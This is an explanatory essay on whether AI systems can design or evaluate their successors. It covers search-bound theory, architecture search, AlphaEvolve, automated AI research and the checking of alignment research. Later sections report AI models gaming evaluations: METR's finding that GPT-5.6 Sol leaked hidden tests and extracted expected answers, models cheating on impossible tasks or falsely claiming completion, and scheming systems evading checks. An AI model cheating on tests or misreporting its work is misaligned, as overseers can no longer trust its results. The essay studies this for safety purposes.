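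Voting removes independent errors. Suppose each of 101 players has a 60% chance of finding the right move and otherwise chooses the same wrong one. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the right move looks bad to most players, and each has only a 40% chance of finding it, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Voting makes an error that most players share more consistent than it was in any one player.

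The program's results fit this account. A version trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the games, since averaging corrects fewer mistakes when players tend to choose the same moves.

Most chess positions after the opening occur only once in a collection of games, so the program can't just count the players' votes for each move in exactly the same position. It has to treat different positions as similar and combine what people did in them. Its standard of similarity came from the transformer's own inductive bias and from what it learned across millions of moves, not from the players.

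### Whose bias does the work?

Shared errors are a serious problem for a method that relies on a weaker teacher. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that students gained more from weak teachers when teacher and student had learned different things. They also found that language models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable. If this continues, replacing human teachers with many AI teachers would remove fewer errors than their number suggests. Human teachers also share errors, because they have similar senses and instincts, and often a similar education.

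Sometimes the student already knows enough to learn without a teacher. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a pretrained model questions with no labels. They searched for a set of logically consistent answers in which the model could predict each answer from all the others, and then trained the model on those answers. On tests of whether a mathematical solution is correct and whether a claim is true, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels.

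If a model can get this far without labels, then a good result in a weak-to-strong experiment is poor evidence that the teacher passed on its way of generalising. The labels may only have indicated which of the student's existing concepts to use. That could be enough for a designer who only wants the student to perform well. McCoy and Griffiths had better evidence of transfer because they removed parts of the intended prior and checked what the network lost. The weak-to-strong experiments include no such comparison.

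Wen and colleagues also found a limit to the method. They invented a person who likes poems that mention the sun and tested whether the model could pick out the poems this person would prefer. Without labels, it did no better than guessing, because that preference isn't prominent in a model trained on everybody's writing. People therefore have to supply information about their particular preferences themselves.

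Truth has a better chance of being prominent, but "what people would believe" is also a coherent concept, and a model trained on a lot of human writing will represent it well. When people share a mistake, their labels fit that concept better than they fit the truth. On such questions, a student that learns its teachers' way of answering and a student that corrects them will both look consistent, but the one that repeats the mistake will fit the labels better.

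## Does handing the design to a capable system remove the difficulty or move it?

A designer who doesn't know which inductive bias a learner needs could ask a capable AI system to find one. Engineers already do this in a limited way when they have a program try thousands of network designs. But somebody still has to choose or build the designing system, and that system needs its own bias to find good designs. If choosing that bias well is as hard as the original problem, handing over the design has only moved the difficulty.

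### The search for a search

Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, argue that finding a good way to search is at least as hard as the search itself. Suppose a prize is in one of 1,000 boxes and a searcher may open only one. A blind guess succeeds with probability 1/1000. The searcher might look for a better method, such as tossing a coin to choose between box 17 and box 482. There are 499,500 methods of this kind, one for each pair of boxes. The box with the prize is in 999 of the pairs, so 1 method in 500 succeeds half of the time and the others always fail. A searcher who picks one of these methods at random has a 1/500 × 1/2 = 1/1000 chance of success, the same as a blind guess.

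To generalise this, Dembski and Marks treat a search as a probability distribution over the places where it might end up. They prove that if all such distributions are equally likely, the average search does exactly as well as a blind one. The rest follows from Markov's inequality, a standard result about averages. Let p be the chance that a blind search succeeds, and let s be the share of searches that succeed with probability q or more. These searches contribute at least s × q to the average. No search contributes less than zero, and the average is p, so

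s × q ≤ p, and therefore s ≤ p/q.

With p = 1/1000 and q = 1/2, at most 1 search in 500 is good enough. The bound holds for any unbiased collection of searches, meaning one whose average success equals that of blind search. The coin-toss methods reach the bound exactly, but most collections fall far below it. Dembski and Marks calculate that the share of searches that are good enough is (1 − q)^(K−1) when all distributions are equally likely and the target is one place among K. For 1,000 boxes and q = 1/2, that is less than one in 10³⁰⁰, because almost every distribution spreads its probability thinly over many boxes.

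Dembski and Marks measure a search's advantage over blind search in bits, as log₂(q/p), where p is the blind search's chance of success and q is the other search's. Raising the chance from 1/1000 to 1/2 is an advantage of about 9 bits, and picking out one search in 500 also takes about 9 bits. They call this balance conservation of information. Ashby had used the example of a secretary with a telephone directory to argue that no conservation law applies to selection. On Dembski and Marks's account, the extra bits came from whoever compiled the directory.

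The same reasoning applies to a search for a search for a search, and so to an AI system that designs the designer of another system. In one of their examples, a target is hidden on a 4 by 4 grid, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/16. Someone then restricts the search to either the right-hand column or the bottom three rows, with equal probability. The chance of success rises to 1/6 if the target is in the bottom right corner, but falls to 1/24 if it is in the bottom left. An assumption made at a higher level therefore improves the search below if it is correct and worsens it if it is mistaken.

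### Do real designers choose at random?

Dembski was a senior fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of an intelligent designer. In *Conservation of Information Made Simple*, on the site Evolution News & Views, he writes that conservation of information is gaining currency among supporters of intelligent design. The inequality is correct regardless of how its supporters want to use it. The dispute is about whether it applies to real searches, and critics have mostly addressed this question in the case of evolution.

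*Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) responds to an argument by Dembski that used the no-free-lunch theorem. Häggström compares the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down on a table. No order of turning over the cards is better than any other, but only because somebody shuffled them. The shuffle corresponds to the theorem's assumption of a uniform distribution, and Häggström points out that uniform distributions rarely describe physical or biological systems well. If fitness were assigned to DNA sequences at random, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as harmful as replacing all of it with random letters, and mutations occur often enough that we would all be dead.

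In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) respond to a later paper in which Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert state the p/q bound. They object that most of the "searches" it counts ignore fitness, and some even move towards worse organisms. For comparison, they imagine a DNA sequence 1,000 letters long. Each letter can change into three others, so every sequence has 3,000 neighbours one letter away. A simple climber starts from a random sequence and moves to the fittest neighbour if that is an improvement. After one step, it is at the fittest sequence of all if it started there or at any of that sequence's neighbours, so it is 3,001 times as likely to succeed as a blind guess.

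The climber does well even without a pattern to exploit. When English simulated it on fitness values assigned at random, it typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all others. Felsenstein and English add that the laws of physics make real fitness much smoother than random values, since small changes tend to have small effects. Dembski and his colleagues would count that smoothness as information that needs a source. Felsenstein and English reply that the origin of physical laws is a question for cosmologists. Engineers don't need to answer it either, because a search can use the regularities of our world even if no one can explain them.

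In *The Famine of Forte*, Montañez (2016) proves a version for machine learning in which the algorithm is fixed and the problems vary. The algorithm can succeed with probability q on at most a fraction p/q of the possible problems. He presents this as an answer to critics of uniform weights, since the count doesn't depend on how often each problem occurs. But a tiny share of the possible problems can account for most of those people meet. Montañez accepts that an algorithm can do better on average if the real distribution favours problems that suit it.

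He also derives a limit that shows where success has to come from:

q ≤ (I + D + 1) / log₂(1/p).

Here I is the number of bits of information the available data carry about the target's location, and D measures how far that location is from being uniformly random. For a prize that is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 boxes, D is 0 and log₂(1/p) is about 10. A search that succeeds half the time then needs data carrying at least about 4 bits about the prize's location, no matter who collected the data.

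Someone who wants an AI system to do design work can try several on earlier design problems and keep the one that does best, rather than pick one at random. Dembski and Marks are right that a good choice takes information, but the trials supply it, even if the person choosing never learns why the winner works. Their argument is stronger where trials are uninformative, as they would be if an honest successor and one that only says what people will accept got the same test results.

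### Learning a bias from many tasks

Baxter, in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), worked out how much trials on earlier problems can help. In his model, the learner trains on many tasks from an *environment* of related ones. For example, recognising each handwritten letter is a separate task, but correcting small rotations and shifts in the image first helps with all of them. The designer supplies a family of hypothesis spaces, and the learner searches for one that contains good solutions to most of the tasks. The chosen space then serves as a hard bias for later tasks.

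Baxter applies this to neural networks that use the same features for every task, as a network might use the same edge detectors to recognise many objects. If the learner studies n tasks together, the number of examples it needs for each grows no faster than in proportion to

a + b/n.

The number a is what a task would require if the learner already knew the right features, and b reflects the variety of features it must choose from. The table uses a = 10 and b = 1,000 and treats the formula as exact.

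| Tasks learned together | Examples needed per task | Total examples | Total if learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 | 1,010,000 |

The learner has to find a good bias only once, and it can spread that work over all the tasks. After that, each task takes little more work than it would have if an expert had supplied the bias.

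The figures in the table guarantee good results only on the tasks the learner studied. To guarantee that the features will also suit new tasks from the same environment, the number of tasks must grow in proportion to b as well. The constants are large. Baxter's general theorem requires more than 50,000 tasks even for a loose guarantee that the average error on new tasks will be at most 10 percentage points higher than on the old ones. This is a worst case, and real learners can do much better. In one experiment that Baxter mentions, a program learned from 400 Japanese characters how to judge whether two images were similar, then used the same measure to learn 2,600 new characters.

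Baxter's theorem is compatible with Dembski and Marks's because it assumes that earlier problems resemble later ones, which they don't in an unbiased collection. The designer still has to supply a measure of error, a source of related tasks, and a family of hypothesis spaces with a good one in it, but can do so without knowing which bias is right. For handwriting, a designer needs labelled letters and a flexible network, and can leave the learner to discover that small rotations don't matter.

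The guarantee is also about average error across tasks. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to bound the share of new tasks that can go badly. If the average error is 1%, at most 2% of tasks can have an error of 50% or more. That would be acceptable for handwriting, but less so if the 2% included the decisions that mattered most. Baxter also notes, in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020), that such models offer little insight into reinforcement learning.

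A designer might try to instil good aims by training a system on thousands of tasks in which people can recognise good conduct. Baxter's guarantee would not extend to tasks that people cannot judge, which belong to a different environment because a system can deceive people on them without being caught.

### Searching for network architectures

The first big attempts to automate neural network design dealt with architecture. In *neural architecture search*, a program proposes many ways of wiring a network, measures how well each one works after training, and uses the results to propose better ones. The early versions took a lot of computation. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google described a search that trained 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics processors at once.

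Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, replaced the search strategy in these programs with random choice to see how much that strategy contributed. They tested this in the search space of DARTS, a leading method that uses gradient descent to choose an architecture. Their version picked architectures at random and compared them using one set of weights shared by all the candidates, which avoided training each from scratch. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the architectures it found had an error rate of about 2.9%, compared with about 2.8% for DARTS. At predicting English text, random search did slightly better than DARTS.

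The likely reason is that people had already done most of the designing. The program in these experiments wired together a small module from a short list of operations that researchers knew to be useful, such as convolutions, and then stacked copies of it in a pattern that people had also chosen. If one design in 20 in such a space is excellent, 60 random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one in a million were excellent, the same chance would take about three million picks. By choosing the space, researchers had made excellent designs common enough for random search to find one.

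Li and Talwalkar surveyed architecture search papers from leading conferences and found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of the methods, because none of the papers with published code gave the random seeds. Most papers reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single run. Readers of such a paper can't tell whether a good result came from the search method, the search space, or luck.

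### Building a learning algorithm from arithmetic

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried to leave much less of the design to people. Their system evolved whole learning algorithms from simple mathematical operations such as adding, multiplying and taking an average. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from an example. All three started empty. The system repeatedly copied one of the better programs, changed an instruction at random and tested the result on small learning tasks.

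With this method, the system rediscovered linear regression and then small neural networks trained by gradient descent, without being given either idea. On simplified photographs from CIFAR-10, it added refinements that researchers had also invented, such as averaging the weights from different moments in training. The tasks influenced what it found. It evolved a way to add noise, which discourages memorisation, when there were few training examples, and a way to take smaller steps as training went on when training had to be fast.

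Real and colleagues estimated that as few as one in 10¹² programs in this space could learn even a trivial task, so random search had practically no chance. Evolution succeeded because a partly working program is a useful starting point for a better one, which is the kind of regularity that Felsenstein and English describe in DNA. Removing people's knowledge from the search space therefore made the search much harder, but not impossible.

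In AutoML-Zero, people still chose the operations, the three-part structure, the tasks and the score. The search found algorithms that human researchers already knew, or close variants of them. AutoML-Zero is therefore good evidence that a search can find a learning algorithm without built-in knowledge of how learning works, but weak evidence that it can find a better one than people already know.

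### Evolving programs with a language model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to suggest changes to programs instead of making the changes at random. The system, described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model receives some of the better ones and writes modified versions. An *evaluator*, the test used to choose which programs to keep, scores each new version, and the best ones go into the next round. The system also keeps some variety to avoid getting stuck on one idea, for instance by preserving good programs of different lengths.

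A language model trained on a great deal of code learns an inductive bias from human programmers, so the designer can leave the search space almost completely open and still get mostly sensible candidates. This works like Ashby's telephone directory on an enormous scale, since the people who wrote the code didn't know what problem somebody would later use it for.

Some of AlphaEvolve's results have improved AI systems. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped to shorten the training of its own successor. But a 1% saving is too small to drive rapid self-improvement, and engineers can't keep speeding up the same calculation by 23% indefinitely.

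Others soon built similar systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. It also outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine when all three had the same budget. So the general method does not depend on one company's models, though the best results might.

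Users still have to supply the evaluator. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which is about speeding up calculations on encrypted data, a programmer starts by giving the system an initial program, an evaluator and expert guidance on the task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding out which constraints they had failed to state and which scores would guide the system to valid solutions. They often discovered what they should have asked for only by looking at what the system produced.

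A stronger search makes mistakes in an evaluator more harmful. Suppose the task is to pack shapes into a box, and the evaluator checks for overlaps only at points on a grid. Shapes that overlap between the points will pass, and they will get the best scores because they take up less room. If one candidate in 10,000 has such an overlap, a search that tries 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a search that tries 100,000 is almost certain to find one and will then choose it. A mathematician can spot the overlap in the winning packing and fix the test.

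### How much AI research do AI systems do?

AI companies now use their systems for much more of the work of building new ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But writing code is only part of design, and a programmer who decides what to build and lets Claude write it still makes the main choices.

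Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure who makes those choices. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led, so the figure would be too high if the models overrate themselves. The increase over six months is probably too large for such errors to explain completely, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

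OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. The system works under human direction, and people still decide what to research. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

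An independent test gave a less favourable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

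Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and researchers may be hard on work that competes with their own. Still, the test included a part of research that the companies' figures don't always cover. AlphaEvolve gets a score for every program it writes. An open research question has no such score, so the agents had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer it and whether the answer was convincing. The people who knew the subject best thought the agents had decided badly.

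| Case | Objective and evaluator | Search space | What people no longer had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search in Li and Talwalkar's tests | People chose the task and measured accuracy | People listed the operations and fixed the overall pattern | Choose how to wire the operations together |
| AutoML-Zero | People chose the learning tasks and the score | People chose simple operations and a three-part program | Invent the learning algorithm |
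| AlphaEvolve | People described the problem and wrote the evaluator | Almost any program, narrowed by what the language model suggests | Think of improvements and try them out |
| Claude at Anthropic, August 2026 | People supervised the work | The company's own AI research | Lead about a quarter of the work |
| OpenAI's research intern | People set priorities and often intervened | Well-defined tasks | Carry out tasks that take a few days |
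| Agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues | People posed the questions and judged the answers | Open-ended | Do the engineering |

People also supplied the computing power in every case. Automation has gone furthest with the search space. Researchers in 2019 had to list the parts that a good network might contain, but a user of AlphaEvolve can start from a naive program and leave the rest to the language model. Not knowing which designs are promising is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was. People still supply most of the objectives and evaluators, and these have to be better when the designing system is more capable, because it will find more of their flaws.

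Designers could ask an AI system to write the evaluator as well. This helps when people can test evaluators against known cases. For example, if mathematicians have a hundred correct proofs and a hundred subtly wrong ones, they can see which proposed checker tells them apart. Baxter's theorem suggests that experience with many evaluators could make the next one easier to write. But people still have to know which proofs are correct. If they want to know whether a new system will stay honest when nobody can check it, they may have no known cases, and the AI system writing the evaluator would lack the same information the designers lack.

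### Designs without explanations

People who hand over the design can also lose their understanding of the result. In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint distinguishes two ways of engineering something. In what he calls design, people build a thing out of parts and keep reorganising it so that each part has a short, accurate description. Flint calls a part together with its description an *abstraction layer*. For example, a programmer can use a database knowing that it stores rows in tables, without knowing how it arranges them in memory. In search, people specify an objective and let a program try many candidates until one scores well.

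Search doesn't need abstraction layers, because a candidate's score doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain it. Flint argues that the results will usually be hard to understand because most possible designs are. For example, only a tiny fraction of valid Python programs are tidy enough for a software company to accept. Even if a search started from a tidy design, most changes that improved the score would make the design less tidy.

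Flint illustrates the drawback with a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, in a setting where one wrong answer would kill many people. Someone who knows no sorting algorithm could train a neural network to do it. This is about as favourable a case as search could have, because the objective is perfectly clear and the training examples are unlimited. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would not trust it, because the tests always have a longest list and a largest number, and the network might fail beyond them.

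Simple arithmetic supports him. A computer could test a sorting program on all 3.6 million or so orders of ten different numbers in moments. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and testing them all would take 77 years at a billion tests a second. But someone who understands a short sorting program can prove that it works for lists of any length. In practice, people rely on this kind of understanding for anything complicated. Flint notes that the American aviation authority approves a new aircraft based on both test flights and the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works.

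Flint wrote that people had learned to automate search but not design, and he proposed research to automate design too, so that design could compete. Language models have since closed some of that gap. They write programs divided into named functions with comments, because the human programmers they learned from did so. AlphaEvolve also produces programs that a person can read, unlike the weights of a network. Readable code is an advantage over what Flint described, particularly when the program is short.

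Handing the design to a capable system doesn't completely remove the difficulty. AlphaEvolve keeps programs based on their scores, so unless the evaluator rewards clarity, a confusing program with a slightly better score will replace a clear one. When an AI system designs another neural network, people may be able to read only the code that trains it. AutoML-Zero's evolved algorithms were a few lines long, and Real and colleagues could work out what they did, but a short training program can produce a network with billions of weights that nobody understands.

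The descriptions may be wrong. Flint warns about explanations that are added afterward to persuade and may not describe what is happening. Engineers who describe a part while building it can usually tell when the description doesn't match. But a language model can write a clear and convincing comment that misdescribes the code, and the comment will survive selection as long as the code scores well.

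## Can people check a design they could not have made?

People who delegate a design to a capable system still have to decide whether to accept the result. Delegation helps them only if judging a design takes less knowledge or effort than producing one. Some problems are clearly easier to check than to solve. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve although anyone can quickly check a finished grid. Nobody knows an equally simple way to check whether an AI system will behave well when people can't monitor it.

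### Why checking is often easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI, argued that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. His field was *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. He wanted to build a system just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can, so that people could concentrate on evaluating its work.

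Football spectators who play badly can still tell which team is winning, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Leike thought the same was true of research. Writing a paper for the NeurIPS conference takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 if four reviewers spend three hours each. Two committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time. Reviewers evidently notice something about quality, but they are far from reliable, and two committees can also agree on a mistake.

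Leike himself listed exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test them in a laboratory, so the market is full of poor products. Checking is also harder when somebody is trying to hide a flaw. A malicious AI system could plant a weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this trick would miss it.

How hard it is to check something depends partly on what its maker has to provide. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, a person given only the product can't confirm that it has exactly two prime factors without finding them, which may be practically impossible. If the maker also provides the two primes, the check is quick. People could likewise require any AI design to come with an argument they can follow, though this would exclude good designs that have no such argument.

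People can also ask other AI systems to look for flaws. A programmer can often confirm a bug quickly once someone points it out, even if finding it would have taken weeks. However, confirming the bugs that were found does not show that there are no others. Leike has since told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not yet really superhuman.

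### A client who doesn't know what to ask for

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people can delegate work they don't understand. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he describes a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert tries to explain why nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that the task is possible in principle. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to an AI system to be in the client's position.

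Such a client may also hire the wrong expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham's remark that a company whose managers lack taste can't recognise a good designer from a portfolio. AI developers have a similar problem when they choose which behaviour to reward in training. If they can't tell good alignment research from bad, they can't reliably train a system to do good research.

In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people would be happy with the results of its plan. The model answers with text that would be likely to follow such a question on the internet. Researchers examine the network and correctly report that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their manager trusts the answer. Nobody has thought to check whether the answer is a forecast, and it isn't. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this one.

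The usual remedy is to try something, see what goes wrong and fix it, but this fails if the client can't see that anything went wrong. Better tools help only when their designer knows which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth gives the example of an aeroplane whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear when landing, because its lever was identical to the flap lever. A small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever fixed this, but only after someone had identified the problem. He therefore mainly advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, since even partial understanding makes them better clients.

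A reviewer of Wentworth's post objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, a point Leike had also made. The objection is a good answer to the claim that people can never judge work beyond their own ability, but it does not show that today's developers know enough to judge alignment research. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* compares judging this research to following a dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how fast AI would take off, which left many people confused in 2021. Both sides could make reasonable points, and the audience could not tell which were correct.

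### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics is one of the best cases for Leike's view. People can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on whether the reader understands the proof or what its writer intended.

OpenAI has used Lean to check some of the mathematics its models produce. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten open problems. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript has 249 pages and that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a step left unproved. On October 6, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

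One person working full-time would need more than four years to review those 722 manuscripts at 12 hours each, Leike's figure for a conference paper. Research mathematics often takes longer to check. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that experts usually have to review this kind of proof to confirm it is correct. A computer can check the Lean proofs without that delay.

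Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from axioms and definitions. A person still has to judge whether the statement expresses the intended claim. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 is a theorem. Lean would also accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes. Similar mistakes are harder to notice in a statement that relies on many technical definitions. A proof with no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) could also rest on an added axiom that assumes the difficult part, although Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

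Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the model behind the August results also translated its arguments into Lean. If the model had misunderstood a problem, it could have made the same mistake in both versions. But an expert who understands the problem, even one who couldn't solve it, can look for such a mistake by reading the formal statement and its definitions, which is much less work than checking 249 pages of argument.

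Machine checking also makes a model's failure rate less important. Willison (2026) observed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems its model had failed to solve. A valid proof remains valid however many attempts came before it. With fallible reviewers, the number of failures would matter, because they would accept some wrong proofs if a model submitted enough of them.

People can't yet apply this method to an AI system's aims because nobody has formally defined what it means for a system to be honest. Even for ordinary software, stating exactly what a program should do can take as much work as writing it.

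### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had much more trouble evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one software task, the model put code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

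Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those five tasks are discarded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The choice of how to score cheating had an even larger effect on METR's estimates.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
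| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; the estimate is beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the estimates robust. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so there was little evidence about long tasks.

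Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success overestimates a model that cheated because it couldn't. To choose correctly, METR would have to know what the model would have done without cheating. Instead, it relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI progress to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

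The evaluator also has to recognise cheating when it happens. METR was somewhat reassured that much of the model's misbehaviour was obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. But METR said a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't usually have.

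### Which alignment research can people judge?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to work out where checking would be good enough. His goal is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building it would not require people to judge arbitrarily advanced research, and the system could then help with harder problems.

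Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they use a measurement such as prediction error to tell whether something has improved. In "normal science", researchers judge whether an experiment was sound and what it means, and further experiments or mathematics can correct them. In "conceptual research", which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people can do little except think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

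Alignment research includes all of these. Reducing how often a model flatters users is number-go-up research, and studying why it flatters them is normal science. Deciding from all the available evidence whether the next system is safe enough to use is at least partly conceptual. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of judging the conceptual work. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know string theory could use the system to reproduce them. The researchers could then use the known results to check whether the physicists' way of judging the system's answers worked.

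He also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem able to invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be weaker evidence. So the more capable a system is, the more people need to know about how it works or how it behaves elsewhere. One option is to train it on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, as in research on weak-to-strong generalisation. But a system that is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing an aim of its own, could behave well on every problem people can check.

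*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if the AI systems doing it aren't scheming. It describes a sequence of systems in which Agent N helps people assess whether Agent N+1 is safe, and Agent N+1 then helps assess its successor. Parts of this work have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about them is systematically wrong. If people train the agents on human approval, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that people don't notice.

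Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an agent saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to human work might not think to look for this.

Even correct studies can support a wrong conclusion if people combine them badly. Suppose a new system seems equally likely to be honest or scheming at first, and each of ten studies produces a result that is twice as likely if the system is honest. If the studies are independent, they multiply the odds of honesty by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being false, and that they provide no evidence if it is false. The chance of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%, about 50 times as high. Studies by copies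 of the same AI system are especially likely to share assumptions, and people may not know what those assumptions are.

Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect worse problems with AI systems, but they don't measure how many errors each group leaves undetected. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed, in 29% of its attempts, to have finished. People caught those cases, so the tests are only indirect evidence about errors that people miss.

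Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues think experiments are easier to judge than overall assessments of safety. They differ mainly over how much success with experiments will help with those assessments. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even routine experiments involve judgements about what to look for and how to interpret a model's behaviour. Researchers can often correct a mistaken judgement by repeating the experiment, but they may not be able to correct one after releasing a dangerous system.

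### Automated researchers and ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested automated research on ten problems that people already know how to measure, including flattery, revealing private information, stating known falsehoods under pressure, and sounding confident without knowing the answer. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a better way to train a small language model.

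The agents read earlier research, proposed methods and wrote the code. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the small model and couldn't use a more capable model's answers as examples. The agents had to describe each method before they saw its result, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. They then shared the results and tried again.

Chen and colleagues used three to five tests of each problem to guide the search. For each test, they measured

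improvement = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

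For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In separate simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case. When the agents used only one test to guide their search, the improvement did not generalise. The varied evaluator that people supplied therefore seems to have been an important part of the design.

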